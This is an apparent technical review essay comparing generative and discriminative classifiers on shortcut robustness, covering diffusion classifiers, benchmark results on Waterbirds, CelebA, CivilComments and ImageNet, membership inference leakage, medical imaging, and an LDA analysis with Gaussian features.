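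Even then, the model can predict one feature from another instead of from the label. If the early words of a comment already suggest that it is toxic, the model can use them to predict the later words, and the label helps less. So the loss makes a generative model learn what core features look like, but only encourages it to learn how they depend on the label. Researchers disagree about whether this is enough for text, and *Generative vs Discriminative?*, by Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, describes the existing evidence as often indirect.

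### Learning a feature and using it

In the earlier example of the bird with webbed-looking feet on a land background, even a perfect generative model followed the shortcut because the background outweighed the feet. The feet add ln(0.9/0.1) = +2.20 to the log ratio for "waterbird", but the background adds ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94 and the prior adds −1.10.

If feet looked webbed in 99% of waterbird photographs and 1% of landbird photographs, they would contribute +4.60, and the probability of "waterbird" would rise from 13.6% to 63.5%. Li and colleagues expect this weighting to favour core features because they assume these agree with the label most consistently. If that assumption is wrong for a dataset, a generative classifier will follow the shortcut.

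A generative model's samples are only a little help in understanding how it classifies. On CelebA, Li and colleagues' classifier had already reached 90% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, when its generated faces still had obvious flaws. They also show that one can mix any unrelated distribution into the model's distribution for each class. If the classes have equal priors, the decisions stay the same because the added part is the same for every label, but the samples can look like anything.

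They nevertheless suggest auditing a model by looking at its samples. As training went on, images generated from one fixed noise pattern came to show a blond man, and blond men are the minority group in CelebA. They take this as a sign that the model was linking hair colour less closely to gender. This is encouraging, but a few images aren't enough to measure how much gender still affects the decision.

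### The cost of a prediction

With K labels and N noise draws per label, a diffusion classifier makes K × N passes through its network for each image, while an ordinary classifier makes one. With 100 draws per label, two labels take 200 passes and 62 labels take 6,200.

Many of those passes test labels that are clearly wrong. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues therefore work in stages, trying every label a few times and then making further draws only for the best candidates. Li and colleagues do the same on FMoW, a dataset of satellite images. The table compares their FMoW settings with those Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues used for a diffusion model trained and tested on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

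| Task | Labels | Noise draws per label | Passes per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, CelebA, Camelyon17 | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| FMoW, in stages | 62 | 100, then 400 more for the best five | 8,200 |
| FMoW, if every label had the full number | 62 | 500 | 31,000 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 250 | 250,000 |
| CivilComments (label-first language model) | 2 | none | 2 |

Each pass also goes through a bigger network. The diffusion model used for the image benchmarks has 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for the smallest discriminative network tested against it.

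Classifying one Pets image took 18 seconds on a single graphics card, even when done in stages. An ImageNet image took about 1,000 seconds with Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image generator. At that rate, 2,000 test images would take one card about 23 days. Running passes in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Li and colleagues call the computation needed for inference "impractically high", especially for diffusion models.

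Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues suggest reducing computation by lowering the resolution, or by letting a weak discriminative model rule out unlikely labels first. If there is a shortcut, the discriminative model may use it and rule out the correct label. The second method also saves no computation when there are only two labels.

More recent work tries to reduce the number of noise draws. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Noise Matters*, observe that different noise patterns can give different predictions for the same image. In their account, noise destroys part of the image and the classifier chooses the label that best helps to restore it, so a good pattern should destroy the parts that distinguish the classes. They learn one pattern for the whole dataset and train a small network that adjusts it to each image.

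With two training examples per class, this method did better on average across eight datasets than averaging over five random noise patterns. At a single time step, it needs only K passes, plus one through the small network. Five patterns are a weak comparison, because earlier diffusion classifiers used hundreds. The method also learns its noise by minimising classification loss, which reintroduces discriminative training. On data like Waterbirds, the learned noise might well concentrate on the background, and none of the eight datasets is a standard test for shortcuts.

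In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) replace the diffusion model with a visual autoregressive model, which predicts an image as a series of tokens. This model can compute an image's likelihood directly, as a language model can for text, so it doesn't have to average over noise draws. They report much faster classification than with diffusion models, and can show which tokens of an image support a label. That could help reveal whether the evidence comes from the bird or the background.

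### Membership inference

A model trained to predict whole inputs may memorise them. In a membership inference attack, someone with access to a classifier's outputs tries to find out whether a particular example was in its training data. If the model was trained on patient records, a successful attack could reveal that someone was a patient.

Makroo, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Modeling p(x)*, attacked text classifiers that they had trained from scratch on public datasets. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that an attack ranks a random training example above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack 1.0. These are averages over the datasets:

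| What the attack uses | Discriminative | Label-first autoregressive | Text diffusion | Masked language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted probability | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Loss on the true label | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| All probabilities and the true label, fed to a trained attack model | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.56 |

The generative models leak most under the strongest attack, though results vary widely between datasets (±0.13 for the figure of 0.81). Makroo and colleagues attribute the leak to p(x). They prove that an attacker's advantage is at most the sum of two parts, one from what the model has learned about inputs and one from what it has learned about labels given inputs. A label-first classifier scores each label by log p(x,y), which includes log p(x), and that term is higher for a text the model has memorised.

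Suppose a training comment gets scores of −50 and −53 for the two labels, and an unseen comment gets −80 and −83. Converting the scores to probabilities gives 95.3% and 4.7% for both comments, which removes the 30-point difference that identifies the training comment. Makroo and colleagues therefore recommend that services return only probabilities.

This explanation is incomplete because the attacks in the table used probabilities, from which p(x) has cancelled out, so memorisation must also have changed the gap between the labels' scores. The generative model also does not always leak more. In a simulation with linear models, logistic regression leaked more as the classes moved further apart, and it could leak as much as its generative counterpart, or more, when both revealed only probabilities.

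The trained attack model scored 0.77 against the label-first classifier in this comparison but only 0.55, close to guessing, against the label-last one. When Makroo and colleagues made the label-last model score the whole sequence once per label, the attack's score rose to 0.95. The label-last model had also memorised its training texts, but its single-pass output hid this. They recommend the label-last model with one pass as the safer choice, but that arrangement gave no protection against the shortcut on CivilComments.

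### Adversarial robustness

An adversarial attack makes a small change to an input so that the classifier gets it wrong. Li and colleagues cite several papers in which generative classifiers withstood such attacks better. Diffusion classifiers plausibly do so because they add random noise that can be much larger than the attacker's change, then average over many draws.

Earlier studies that Li and colleagues cite found that this kind of robustness doesn't carry over to distribution shift. On Waterbirds, for example, a classifier that looks only at the background could be very hard to fool with small changes, because it takes a large change to turn a forest into a lake. It would still misclassify every waterbird on land, the less common background for waterbirds, even though no pixels were manipulated to mislead it.

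Large pretrained generative models are also more robust to artificial corruptions and rely more on shape than on texture. Li and colleagues caution that this may be due to the extra training data, or to diffusion models being trained on noisy images. Neither would stop a model from using a clearly visible background that predicts the label.

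## What the benchmarks show in favour of generative classifiers

Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that generative classifiers resist shortcuts. They compared generative classifiers with ERM and three other discriminative methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, Camelyon17, FMoW and CivilComments, and the generative classifiers had the highest accuracy under distribution shift on all five. The gains vary greatly between datasets, and weak baselines and a pretrained component account for part of the largest gain.

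### The comparison on five datasets

Li and colleagues trained every classifier from scratch because differences in pretraining data would have made the comparison unfair. They gave none of the methods shortcut labels. They chose settings and when to stop training by class-averaged accuracy on in-distribution validation data, since developers rarely know what shift a model will face.

The discriminative image classifiers were ResNets, a standard family of image networks, in three sizes. For these, Li and colleagues tried four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They didn't tune the diffusion model and used its default settings for generating images. Training it took about three days on one graphics card. On CivilComments, the discriminative baseline was a transformer that reads the comment in both directions, and the generative classifier was a label-first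 language model. They tuned the language model for how well it predicted the text, not for how well it classified.

Each cell below gives ID accuracy, then accuracy under shift, both in per cent. Accuracy under shift is measured on the worst group for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, on the new hospital for Camelyon17, and on the worst region in later years for FMoW.

| Dataset | ERM | LfF | JTT | DFR (balancing classes only) | Generative |
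|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 / 32.2 | 86.4 / 28.9 | 88.1 / 32.9 | 90.8 / 31.6 | 96.8 / 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 / 50.5 | 90.8 / 34.0 | 91.9 / 42.1 | 94.1 / 68.9 | 91.2 / 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 / 78.3 | 90.5 / 66.3 | 88.1 / 65.8 | 95.2 / 78.3 | 98.3 / 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 / 27.5 | 49.6 / 31.0 | 52.1 / 31.8 | 39.3 / 26.1 | 62.8 / 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 / 53.3 | 87.9 / 49.4 | 89.2 / 55.6 | 90.1 / 58.1 | 79.8 / 61.4 |

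The generative classifier beats ERM by 47.2 points on Waterbirds, 18.9 on CelebA, 12.5 on Camelyon17, 8.3 on FMoW and 8.1 on CivilComments. It beats the best other method on each dataset by 46.5, 0.5, 12.5, 4.0 and 3.3 points, in the same order. The results have no error ranges, so the half-point gain on CelebA may well be noise.

On CelebA, DFR nearly matches the generative classifier just by balancing the classes, and its in-distribution accuracy is 2.9 points higher. Blond hair is the less common label and blond men are the smallest group, so giving blond examples more weight helps that group even though the method uses no information about gender.

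On CivilComments, the generative classifier's gain on the worst group comes with a drop in ID accuracy from 90.6% to 79.8%, which more than doubles the error rate. Some of this drop is probably due to the equal priors. DFR reaches 58.1% on the worst group and loses only half a point of ID accuracy. Choosing the generative classifier over DFR therefore means gaining 3.3 points on the worst group and losing 10.3 points of ID accuracy.

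LfF and JTT do surprisingly badly under shift, with LfF scoring below ERM on four of the five datasets and JTT on two. Both methods have extra settings that control which examples they emphasise and how strongly, and choosing these by ID accuracy does little to favour values that help a minority. The comparison therefore fairly tests these methods when nobody knows the shortcut, but it does not show the best they can do.

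### Higher accuracy or effective robustness

Li and colleagues plotted in-distribution accuracy against accuracy under shift for many training runs, to separate higher accuracy overall from effective robustness, which is higher accuracy under shift than in-distribution accuracy would predict. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers follow the same trend line as the discriminative ones but are more accurate both in distribution and under shift. On CelebA and CivilComments, they lie above the line, so they show effective robustness. They may also show it on Camelyon17, but the results there are noisy.

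So the largest gain, on Waterbirds, isn't effective robustness. The generative classifier's 79.4% is roughly what the trend would predict for a discriminative network with 96.8% ID accuracy. The gain is still useful, since none of the discriminative methods compared came close to that ID accuracy. But it seems to come from recognising birds better, rather than from giving the background less weight than an equally accurate discriminative network would.

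Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images, and FMoW has about 1,240 per class. A generative lead in ID accuracy on these two datasets fits Ng and Jordan's result that generative classifiers do well when there are few training examples. Camelyon17 fits it less well, because it has the largest training set of the five and the generative classifier still has higher ID accuracy there.

The evidence for effective robustness on CelebA and CivilComments also has weaknesses. In the image plots, all the diffusion results are checkpoints from a single training run, while each discriminative result comes from a separate run. A trend across checkpoints from one run may not match a trend across finished runs with different settings.

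Class balance also matters. On CelebA, DFR's worst-group accuracy is 18.4 points higher than ERM's, while its ID accuracy is only 1.7 points higher. A discriminative classifier can therefore gain far more on the worst group than on average without any knowledge of the shortcut. Class balance could also explain some of the generative classifiers' advantage, because they ignore how common each label is when choosing between labels.

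Li and colleagues found the same pattern on two more datasets, Living-17 (17 classes of animals) and Entity-30 (30 broader classes), where the training and test images of a class come from different subpopulations. Generative classifiers were more accurate under shift than discriminative models with the same ID accuracy, though the advantage was slight on Living-17 and much clearer on Entity-30. The discriminative results came from the paper that introduced the datasets and included models trained with stronger image augmentation or on adversarial examples. Both are common ways of trying to improve robustness, which makes the result somewhat more convincing. Li and colleagues also use a simplified model with Gaussian features to explain why the generative advantage differs between datasets.

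### Tests of the explanation

If the generative objective helps because it keeps supplying a training signal, its gradients should last longer than the discriminative model's, as they did on CivilComments. But Li and colleagues divided each model's gradients by that model's average gradient on the majority group at epoch 5, because architectures produce gradients of different sizes. The comparison therefore shows how the signal changes during training and how the groups differ within one model, but not which model receives the stronger signal.

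Li and colleagues rejected another possible explanation, that modelling text teaches a network better features in general, as pretraining does. They did so because adding the text objective left worst-group accuracy almost unchanged when the label was placed last. In-distribution accuracy hardly changed either, at 91.7% with the text objective and 91.4% without it. Since all three models in the test also had the same number of parameters, the test is the cleanest evidence in the paper that the direction of prediction matters.

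This test also makes the generative classifier's advantage look larger than it is. The discriminative model in the test reached 35.7% on the worst group, but the discriminative bidirectional transformer in the main comparison reached 53.3%. That 17.6-point gap is more than twice the generative classifier's lead over ERM. A developer who wanted a discriminative text classifier would probably start with the stronger architecture. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues have since re-examined the question on CivilComments with standard pretrained text models.

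Model size could also matter, since the diffusion model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest ResNet. Larger ResNets were no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon17. On FMoW, the middle size beat the smallest, but the largest did no better than the middle one. Even the largest ResNet, however, is several times smaller than the diffusion model. The models in the main text comparison were closer in size, and the discriminative transformer was the larger one, with 67 million parameters to the generative model's 42 million. It still did worse on the worst group.

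Making a generative classifier larger doesn't always help. Larger models did better on FMoW and CivilComments, both in distribution and under distribution shift. But on Camelyon17, a model 5.5 times as large was clearly less accurate on data from the new hospital, which Li and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

A diffusion classifier can overfit on Waterbirds too, and its loss on held-out images shows when this happens. Classification accuracy fell as that loss began to rise. On CelebA, accuracy improved as the loss decreased. A developer can therefore use the diffusion loss to decide when to stop training, without shortcut labels or examples of the shift.

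### The pretrained autoencoder and the weak baselines

Li and colleagues trained only part of their generative image classifiers from scratch. They trained the diffusion models themselves, but ran them on the codes of a VAE that other researchers had already trained. The ResNets had no comparable pretrained component.

To measure the effect, Li and colleagues replaced the VAE with principal component analysis (PCA), a simple statistical method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They cut each image into 1,024 patches of 8 × 8 pixels and reduced the 192 colour values in each patch to four numbers. They fitted the PCA separately to each training set, so it used no outside data.

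When PCA replaced the pretrained VAE, accuracy at the new Camelyon17 hospital rose from 90.8% to 93.8%, and results on CelebA also improved. On Waterbirds, however, worst-group accuracy fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. Li and colleagues conclude that the pretrained VAE has no consistent effect, which is fair for the three datasets together. But on Waterbirds the generative classifier's lead over ERM shrank from 47.2 points to 29.5. This drop may be due to the loss of pretraining, or just to the cruder compression. Training the ResNets on the same VAE codes would help show how much the codes contribute.

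The Camelyon17 result is the best image evidence in the paper. Without any pretrained component, the generative classifier beats ERM by 15.5 points on a naturally occurring shift, although accuracy on this dataset varies a lot between runs.

Another problem with the Waterbirds baseline is that ERM's ID accuracy is only 88.8%. Classifying by background alone would give 95% on a set with the training set's proportions, so if Li and colleagues measured ID accuracy on such a set, their network hadn't even learned to use the shortcut fully. A few thousand photographs are probably too few to train a ResNet well from random initial weights, which may be why practitioners usually start from a pretrained one.

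Pretrained networks do much better. Under standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues' network has an average accuracy close to the generative classifier's (97.3% against 96.8%), but its worst-group accuracy is 60.0%, which is 19.4 points below the generative classifier's. If the two papers compute average accuracy the same way, this comparison favours the generative classifier more than the trend line does.

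Other discriminative methods come close to the generative classifier or beat it. On Waterbirds, the best of Puli and colleagues' modified losses, which do not use shortcut labels in training, came within a point of it, and Group DRO, which does use them, scored higher, at 86.0%. On CelebA, Group DRO and all of the modified losses scored higher than the generative classifier. These experiments differ in their training setups and in how they chose settings, so small differences between them mean little. Still, given these results, Li and colleagues' claim of state-of-the-art performance applies only to their own conditions, in which every method is trained from scratch without information about the shortcut.

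Li and colleagues made one comparison with a pretrained discriminative network, a ResNet-50 trained on the 1.2 million labelled photographs of ImageNet and fine-tuned on CelebA. Pretraining helped, but at a given ID accuracy the network's worst-group accuracy remained well below the generative classifier's. This is good evidence for the generative classifier's effective robustness on CelebA, because the discriminative network was trained on far more data. Li and colleagues call the comparison preliminary, and it doesn't cover Waterbirds, where pretraining seems to matter most.

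### ImageNet

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues had already found some effective robustness in a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet. They compared it with seven discriminative networks, a mix of ResNets and vision transformers (ViTs), trained on the same photographs. They tested the models on ordinary ImageNet images and three other sets: ImageNetV2, a later collection that follows ImageNet's original procedure; ImageNet-A, photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified; and ObjectNet, everyday objects in unusual positions and surroundings. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the diffusion classifier and four of the seven networks.

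| Test set | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ViT-L/32 | ViT-B/16 | Diffusion classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.6 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 81.5 | 77.3 |
| ImageNetV2 | 63.2 | 66.8 | 65.6 | 69.7 | 64.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.0 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 9.4 | 19.6 |
| ObjectNet | 35.6 | 38.2 | 29.9 | 37.8 | 32.3 |

The diffusion classifier scored more than twice as high on ImageNet-A as the best discriminative network, even though its training used only random horizontal flips as augmentation. On ImageNetV2 it was no better than other models with similar ImageNet accuracy, and on ObjectNet it was behind both ResNets. They tested only 1,000 images from each of these two sets to save computation, so each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The ImageNet-A score rests on 5,000 images and is much more precise. (Their introduction gives 80.1% for ImageNet, which is higher than the 77.3% in their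 own comparison.)

ImageNet-A probably exaggerates the gain because it contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, which gives an advantage to any model that makes different mistakes. The vision transformers, which are also discriminative, beat the ResNets on it too. The result shows that a diffusion classifier fails on different images, but the other two test sets give no sign that it is more robust in general.

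They also built two classifiers from Stable Diffusion, a generator trained on a huge collection of captioned images. The first compared denoising errors using the class names as prompts, with no training on labelled images, and scored 58.9% on ImageNet and 38.3% on ObjectNet. The second, a discriminative ResNet-50 trained on Stable Diffusion's internal features with labelled images, scored 56.6% on ImageNet but only 10.2% on ObjectNet.

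The difference could come from the labels rather than from classifying generatively, even though both classifiers depend on the same generator and are about equally accurate on ImageNet. The denoising classifier never trained on ImageNet's labels, so it couldn't learn which backgrounds happen to go with them there. CLIP, a discriminative model that learns to match images with captions, didn't train on those labels either. Its ResNet-50 version scored 58.2% on ImageNet and 40.0% on ObjectNet, almost the same as the denoising classifier. A larger model of the same type reached 76.8% and 69.2%.

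The generative method does slightly better on Winoground, a test in which a model has to match two images to two captions that contain the same words in a different order. Because the words are the same, a model can't succeed through the shortcut of checking which words fit an image. Stable Diffusion scored 34.0%, the larger CLIP-type model 33.0% and random guessing 25%. The advantage came from captions that swap objects. When the swapped words described a relation or a property, all the models scored near chance.

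### Shape bias and human-like errors

Standard image networks tend to recognise objects by texture, whereas people rely on shape. Texture can be a shortcut because it often predicts the label in ordinary photographs but may not in a sketch or silhouette. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2024) tested whether large image generators rely more on shape, as people do. They built classifiers from two diffusion models, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, and one autoregressive model, Parti.

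To measure shape bias, they used images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a dog with the texture of clocks:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

They also measured average accuracy on 17 sets of unusual or distorted images, including sketches, blurred pictures and rotated ones. Finally, they compared the models' errors with those of 90 people. Two observers who are each right on 90% of images will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them by chance. Error consistency (Cohen's kappa) corrects for this:

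$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.90 and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.82, kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44.

| Model | Shape bias | OOD accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
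| Imagen | 99% | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one prompt | 80% | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 57% | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B (discriminative, 4 billion training images) | 87% | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, diffusion noise in training | 57% | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, diffusion noise in training and testing | 78% | 0.43 | 0.18 |

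People's average shape bias is 96%, with individuals ranging from 92% to 99%, so all three generators fall within the human range. Imagen's errors also match people's more closely than any other model's do, though much less closely than people's errors match each other. But the most accurate model on the unusual images is ViT-22B, a very large discriminative network.

The generators learned from large collections of captioned images, so their shape bias could come from the data. CLIP also learned from captioned images, and has a shape bias of 80% when it uses the same single prompt as the generators. With a set of 80 prompts, its shape bias drops to 57% while its accuracy rises to 0.71. Training data and prompts can therefore greatly change the shape bias of a model that isn't generative. Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that their models differ in size, image resolution, training data and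 language encoder. For example, Imagen received images of 64 × 64 pixels, which have lost much of their fine texture.

Noise is another likely cause of the shape bias. It hides fine texture more than overall shape, so a model trained on noisy images should learn to use shape. Jaini and colleagues tested this by training and testing an ordinary ResNet-50 on images with diffusion-style noise. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 78% without any generative training. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because Parti doesn't use it and still has a shape bias of 92%.

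The same experiment shows why shape bias is a poor measure of robustness. As the ResNet's shape bias rose to 78%, its accuracy on the unusual images fell from 0.56 to 0.43. The formula leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, so a network can have a high shape bias and still be wrong most of the time. For example, a network that chose the shape on 39 images out of 100, the texture on 11 and something else on 50 would have a shape bias of 78%.

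### Medical images

A classifier that resists shortcuts would be useful for medical images, since hospitals differ in their equipment and patients. Apart from the Camelyon17 result, though, the evidence is mostly about ordinary accuracy. In *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty for Free*, Favero, Saremi and colleagues (2025) tested whether diffusion classifiers could detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays from CheXpert and melanoma in photographs of skin lesions from ISIC. Both datasets contained equal numbers of positive and negative images.

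The diffusion classifier lets each noise draw vote for the label with the lower denoising error, instead of averaging the errors across draws. Draws with a lot of noise produce large, erratic errors that can dominate an average, and voting limits the influence of each draw. Voting improved accuracy, especially with many draws. All the diffusion results below use voting over 501 draws, which took 3.72 seconds per image.

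| Classifier | Accuracy on CheXpert | Accuracy on ISIC |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks (four) | 90.4–91.6% | 93.1–94.4% |
| Discriminative transformers (three) | 85.1–86.9% | 94.8–95.9% |
| Diffusion models trained from scratch (two) | 84.5–86.1% | 90.4–91.8% |
| Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned | 85.0% | 94.8% |
| Stable Diffusion, not fine-tuned | 48.8% | 39.7% |

Favero and colleagues call the diffusion classifiers competitive, which is true of the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on skin lesions. But the diffusion models trained from scratch do worse there than every discriminative network, and on X-rays the best diffusion model is 5.5 points behind the best convolutional network. Favero and colleagues did little tuning and used little augmentation for the diffusion models, so better results may be possible.

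Each dataset was divided randomly into training and test images. If a hospital marker or a type of camera predicted the diagnosis in training, it would predict it equally well in testing, and a classifier that relied on it would score well. The experiment therefore can't show whether diffusion classifiers use such shortcuts less than discriminative ones do.

The same limit applies to the confidence estimates, which are based on how strongly the votes agree. After the 45% of images with the least certain predictions were removed, the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion correctly classified 100% of the remaining skin lesions and 95% of the remaining X-rays. But a shortcut can make a classifier confidently wrong at a new hospital, and its confidence on familiar data does not show whether this will happen.

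A diffusion classifier may be more useful for finding shortcuts than for avoiding them. Favero and colleagues add noise to an image, rebuild it under the other diagnosis, and map the changes. In their X-ray example, changing the diagnosis from "effusion" to "healthy" reduced the signs of disease in the lungs. If changing the diagnosis had instead removed a label in the corner of the film, a doctor could have seen that the model linked the label with the disease.

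*Deep generative classification of blood cell morphology* presents CytoDiffusion, a diffusion classifier trained on 32,619 images. Ten expert haematologists couldn't distinguish its generated cells from real ones, and the paper takes this as evidence that the model learned the shapes of cells rather than artefacts it could use as shortcuts. But a generator that reproduces its training data perfectly will also reproduce any artefacts in them. If one cell type came mostly from a laboratory with a darker stain, convincing samples of that type would have the darker stain too.

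## When each approach wins: a model with Gaussian features

The five benchmarks differ in too many ways to show why the generative classifier's lead is large on one and small on another. Li and colleagues therefore built artificial data with only a few adjustable properties, and compared a simple generative classifier with a simple discriminative one. With unlimited data, one can work out by hand what each classifier learns.

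### The data and the two classifiers

The label y is +1 or −1, equally often. Each example has three kinds of feature:

- The core feature follows a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation σ.
- The shortcut equals yB with probability 0.9 and −yB otherwise.
- Each of the many noise features follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²_noise, whatever the label.

In terms of Waterbirds, the core feature measures how much the bird looks like a waterbird, σ is how much this varies within a class, and B is how conspicuous the background is. Li and colleagues start with σ = 0.15, so the sign of the core feature gives the right label practically every time. An error would require the feature to be 6.7 standard deviations from its class mean.

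The generative classifier is linear discriminant analysis (LDA). It fits a multivariate normal distribution to each class, with a separate mean for each but one covariance matrix Σ for both, and applies Bayes' rule. The result is a linear boundary with the weights

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{+1} - \mu_{-1})$$

The discriminative classifier is logistic regression without regularisation, which also draws a linear boundary. Naive Bayes would have made the theory easier, but Li and colleagues chose LDA because it assumes less about the data. Rotating the features doesn't change LDA's predictions, but it can change those of naive Bayes.

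### LDA with unlimited data

Given the label, the features are independent, so the covariance matrix is diagonal. Each feature's weight is therefore the difference between its two class means divided by its variance within a class.

For the core feature, the means differ by 2 and the variance is σ², so the weight is 2/σ². The shortcut averages 0.8B in one class and −0.8B in the other, a difference of 1.6B. Its square is always B², so its variance is B² − 0.64B² = 0.36B², and its weight is 1.6B/0.36B² = 4.44/B. The noise features have equal means in both classes and get no weight. The log-odds for y = +1 are then

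$$\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,x_{\text{core}} + \frac{4.44}{B}\,x_{\text{spu}}$$

The shortcut is always B or −B, so it adds or subtracts 4.44 whatever B is, and a conspicuous background has no more influence than a faint one. The core feature contributes 2/σ² on average towards the right label, so it has more influence when it varies less within a class.

At σ = 0.15, the core term averages 88.9, so the shortcut term of 4.44 has little effect. At σ = 0.6, the core term averages only 5.56. On minority examples the shortcut term is subtracted from it, which leaves an average total of 1.11 in favour of the right label, with a standard deviation of 2/σ = 3.33. The total has the wrong sign for 37% of these examples, and LDA misclassifies them. On majority examples the two terms add up to an average of 10.0, which is three standard deviations from zero, and LDA misclassifies 0.13%.

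LDA gives the shortcut too much weight here because it fits a bell curve to a feature that takes only two values. The correct contribution is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, about half of LDA's figure. For y = +1, the fitted curve has mean 0.8B and standard deviation 0.6B, so a shortcut value of −B lies three standard deviations from the mean. Such a value would be very rare under a bell curve, but it occurs one time in ten in these data.

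The table compares LDA at σ = 0.6 with exact Bayes, which uses the true probabilities, and with a classifier that ignores the shortcut.

| Classifier (σ = 0.6, unlimited data) | Shortcut's contribution | Majority error | Minority error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 4.44 | 0.13% | 37% | 3.8% |
| Exact Bayes | 2.20 | 1.0% | 16% | 2.5% |
| Core feature only | 0 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

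LDA has a lower average error than the classifier that uses only the core feature, but it misclassifies nearly eight times as many minority examples. Someone choosing between the two by average accuracy would pick LDA.

The overweighting gets worse as the shortcut becomes more reliable. If the shortcut matched the label 95% of the time, as the background does in Waterbirds, LDA would give it a weight of 9.47 instead of the correct 2.94. At σ = 0.6, LDA would then misclassify 88% of minority examples, while exact Bayes would misclassify 22%.

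So a generative classifier gives more weight to consistent features, which vary little within a class compared with the distance between classes. This protects against shortcuts when the core feature is the most consistent one, as Li and colleagues assume. But the classifier's estimate of consistency depends on its model of the data, and can be wrong if that model is wrong. A generative classifier that modelled the shortcut as a two-valued feature would give it exactly 2.20, so the error comes from modelling it with a bell curve, not from classifying generatively. Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so it is much harder to tell which features a diffusion model of them overweights.

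Logistic regression avoids this mistake. It has to assume a form for the log-odds (*Discriminative classification with generative features*, 2025), but in these data the true log-odds are linear, as it assumes. At σ = 0.6 the two classes also overlap, so with unlimited data it converges to exact Bayes. This agrees with Li and colleagues' experiment, in which LDA became consistently worse than logistic regression, both in distribution and under shift, when they raised σ from 0.15 to 0.6.

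Li and colleagues say that earlier work used their setting to study the failures of discriminative classifiers, but some earlier versions favoured the core feature less. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues used 100 core features with a noise variance of 100 each, and 100 spurious features with a noise variance of 1. They chose these values to push models towards the shortcut, and trained only discriminative models. Repeating the LDA calculation with their values gives an average contribution of 2 from the core features and 4.3 from the shortcut. With unlimited data, LDA would misclassify about 87% of minority examples, while a classifier that used only the core features would misclassify about 16%. Whether LDA resists the shortcut therefore depends on the noise level the experimenter chooses.

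### Few examples and many noise features

At σ = 0.15, both methods classify almost perfectly with enough data. They differ when there are few training examples and many noise features. Li and colleagues used 1,026 features, 1,024 of them noise with a variance of 0.36. They varied the number of training examples and repeated each run with 25 random seeds.

LDA and logistic regression had roughly the same in-distribution accuracy, but LDA was much more accurate on the minority group, with almost no gap between minority and majority. LDA gave the shortcut almost no weight relative to the core feature, even with 16 training examples. Logistic regression gave the shortcut considerable weight until it had thousands of examples, and gave more weight to the noise than LDA did.

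Logistic regression behaves this way because any 32 examples with 1,024 noise features are separable, and training then approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every example a margin of 1. With 29 majority and 3 minority examples, we can ignore the small variation in the core feature and treat the examples' noise vectors as perpendicular to each other, which is nearly true with so many features. Each noise vector has a squared length of about 1,024 × 0.36 = 369.

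- Using the core feature alone takes a weight of 1, so the cost is 1.
- Using the shortcut, and correcting the 3 minority examples with noise, costs 1/B² + 4 × 3/369. The 4 appears because the noise has to raise each minority margin from −1 to +1, and doubling a weight quadruples its cost. For B = 3 the total is 0.14.
- Memorising all 32 examples through their noise costs 32/369, or 0.09.

The core feature requires the largest weight norm of the three, even though it is the only one that works on every new example. The solution with the smallest norm mixes all three. The next table shows what that mixture does under the same simplifications. The first two columns of numbers show how much of the required margin of 1 comes from the core feature and, on majority examples, from the shortcut. The rest comes from noise.

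| Shortcut size | From the core feature | From the shortcut | New majority examples correct | New minority examples correct | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcut | 0.08 | 0 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| B = 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 81% | 54% | 78% |
| B = 3 | 0.06 | 0.34 | over 99% | 1% | 90% |

Without a shortcut, logistic regression memorises the training examples and does poorly on new ones. A large shortcut raises its average accuracy to 90%, but almost entirely by sacrificing accuracy on the minority group. Li and colleagues also found in their experiment that logistic regression reached good in-distribution accuracy only by relying on the shortcut.

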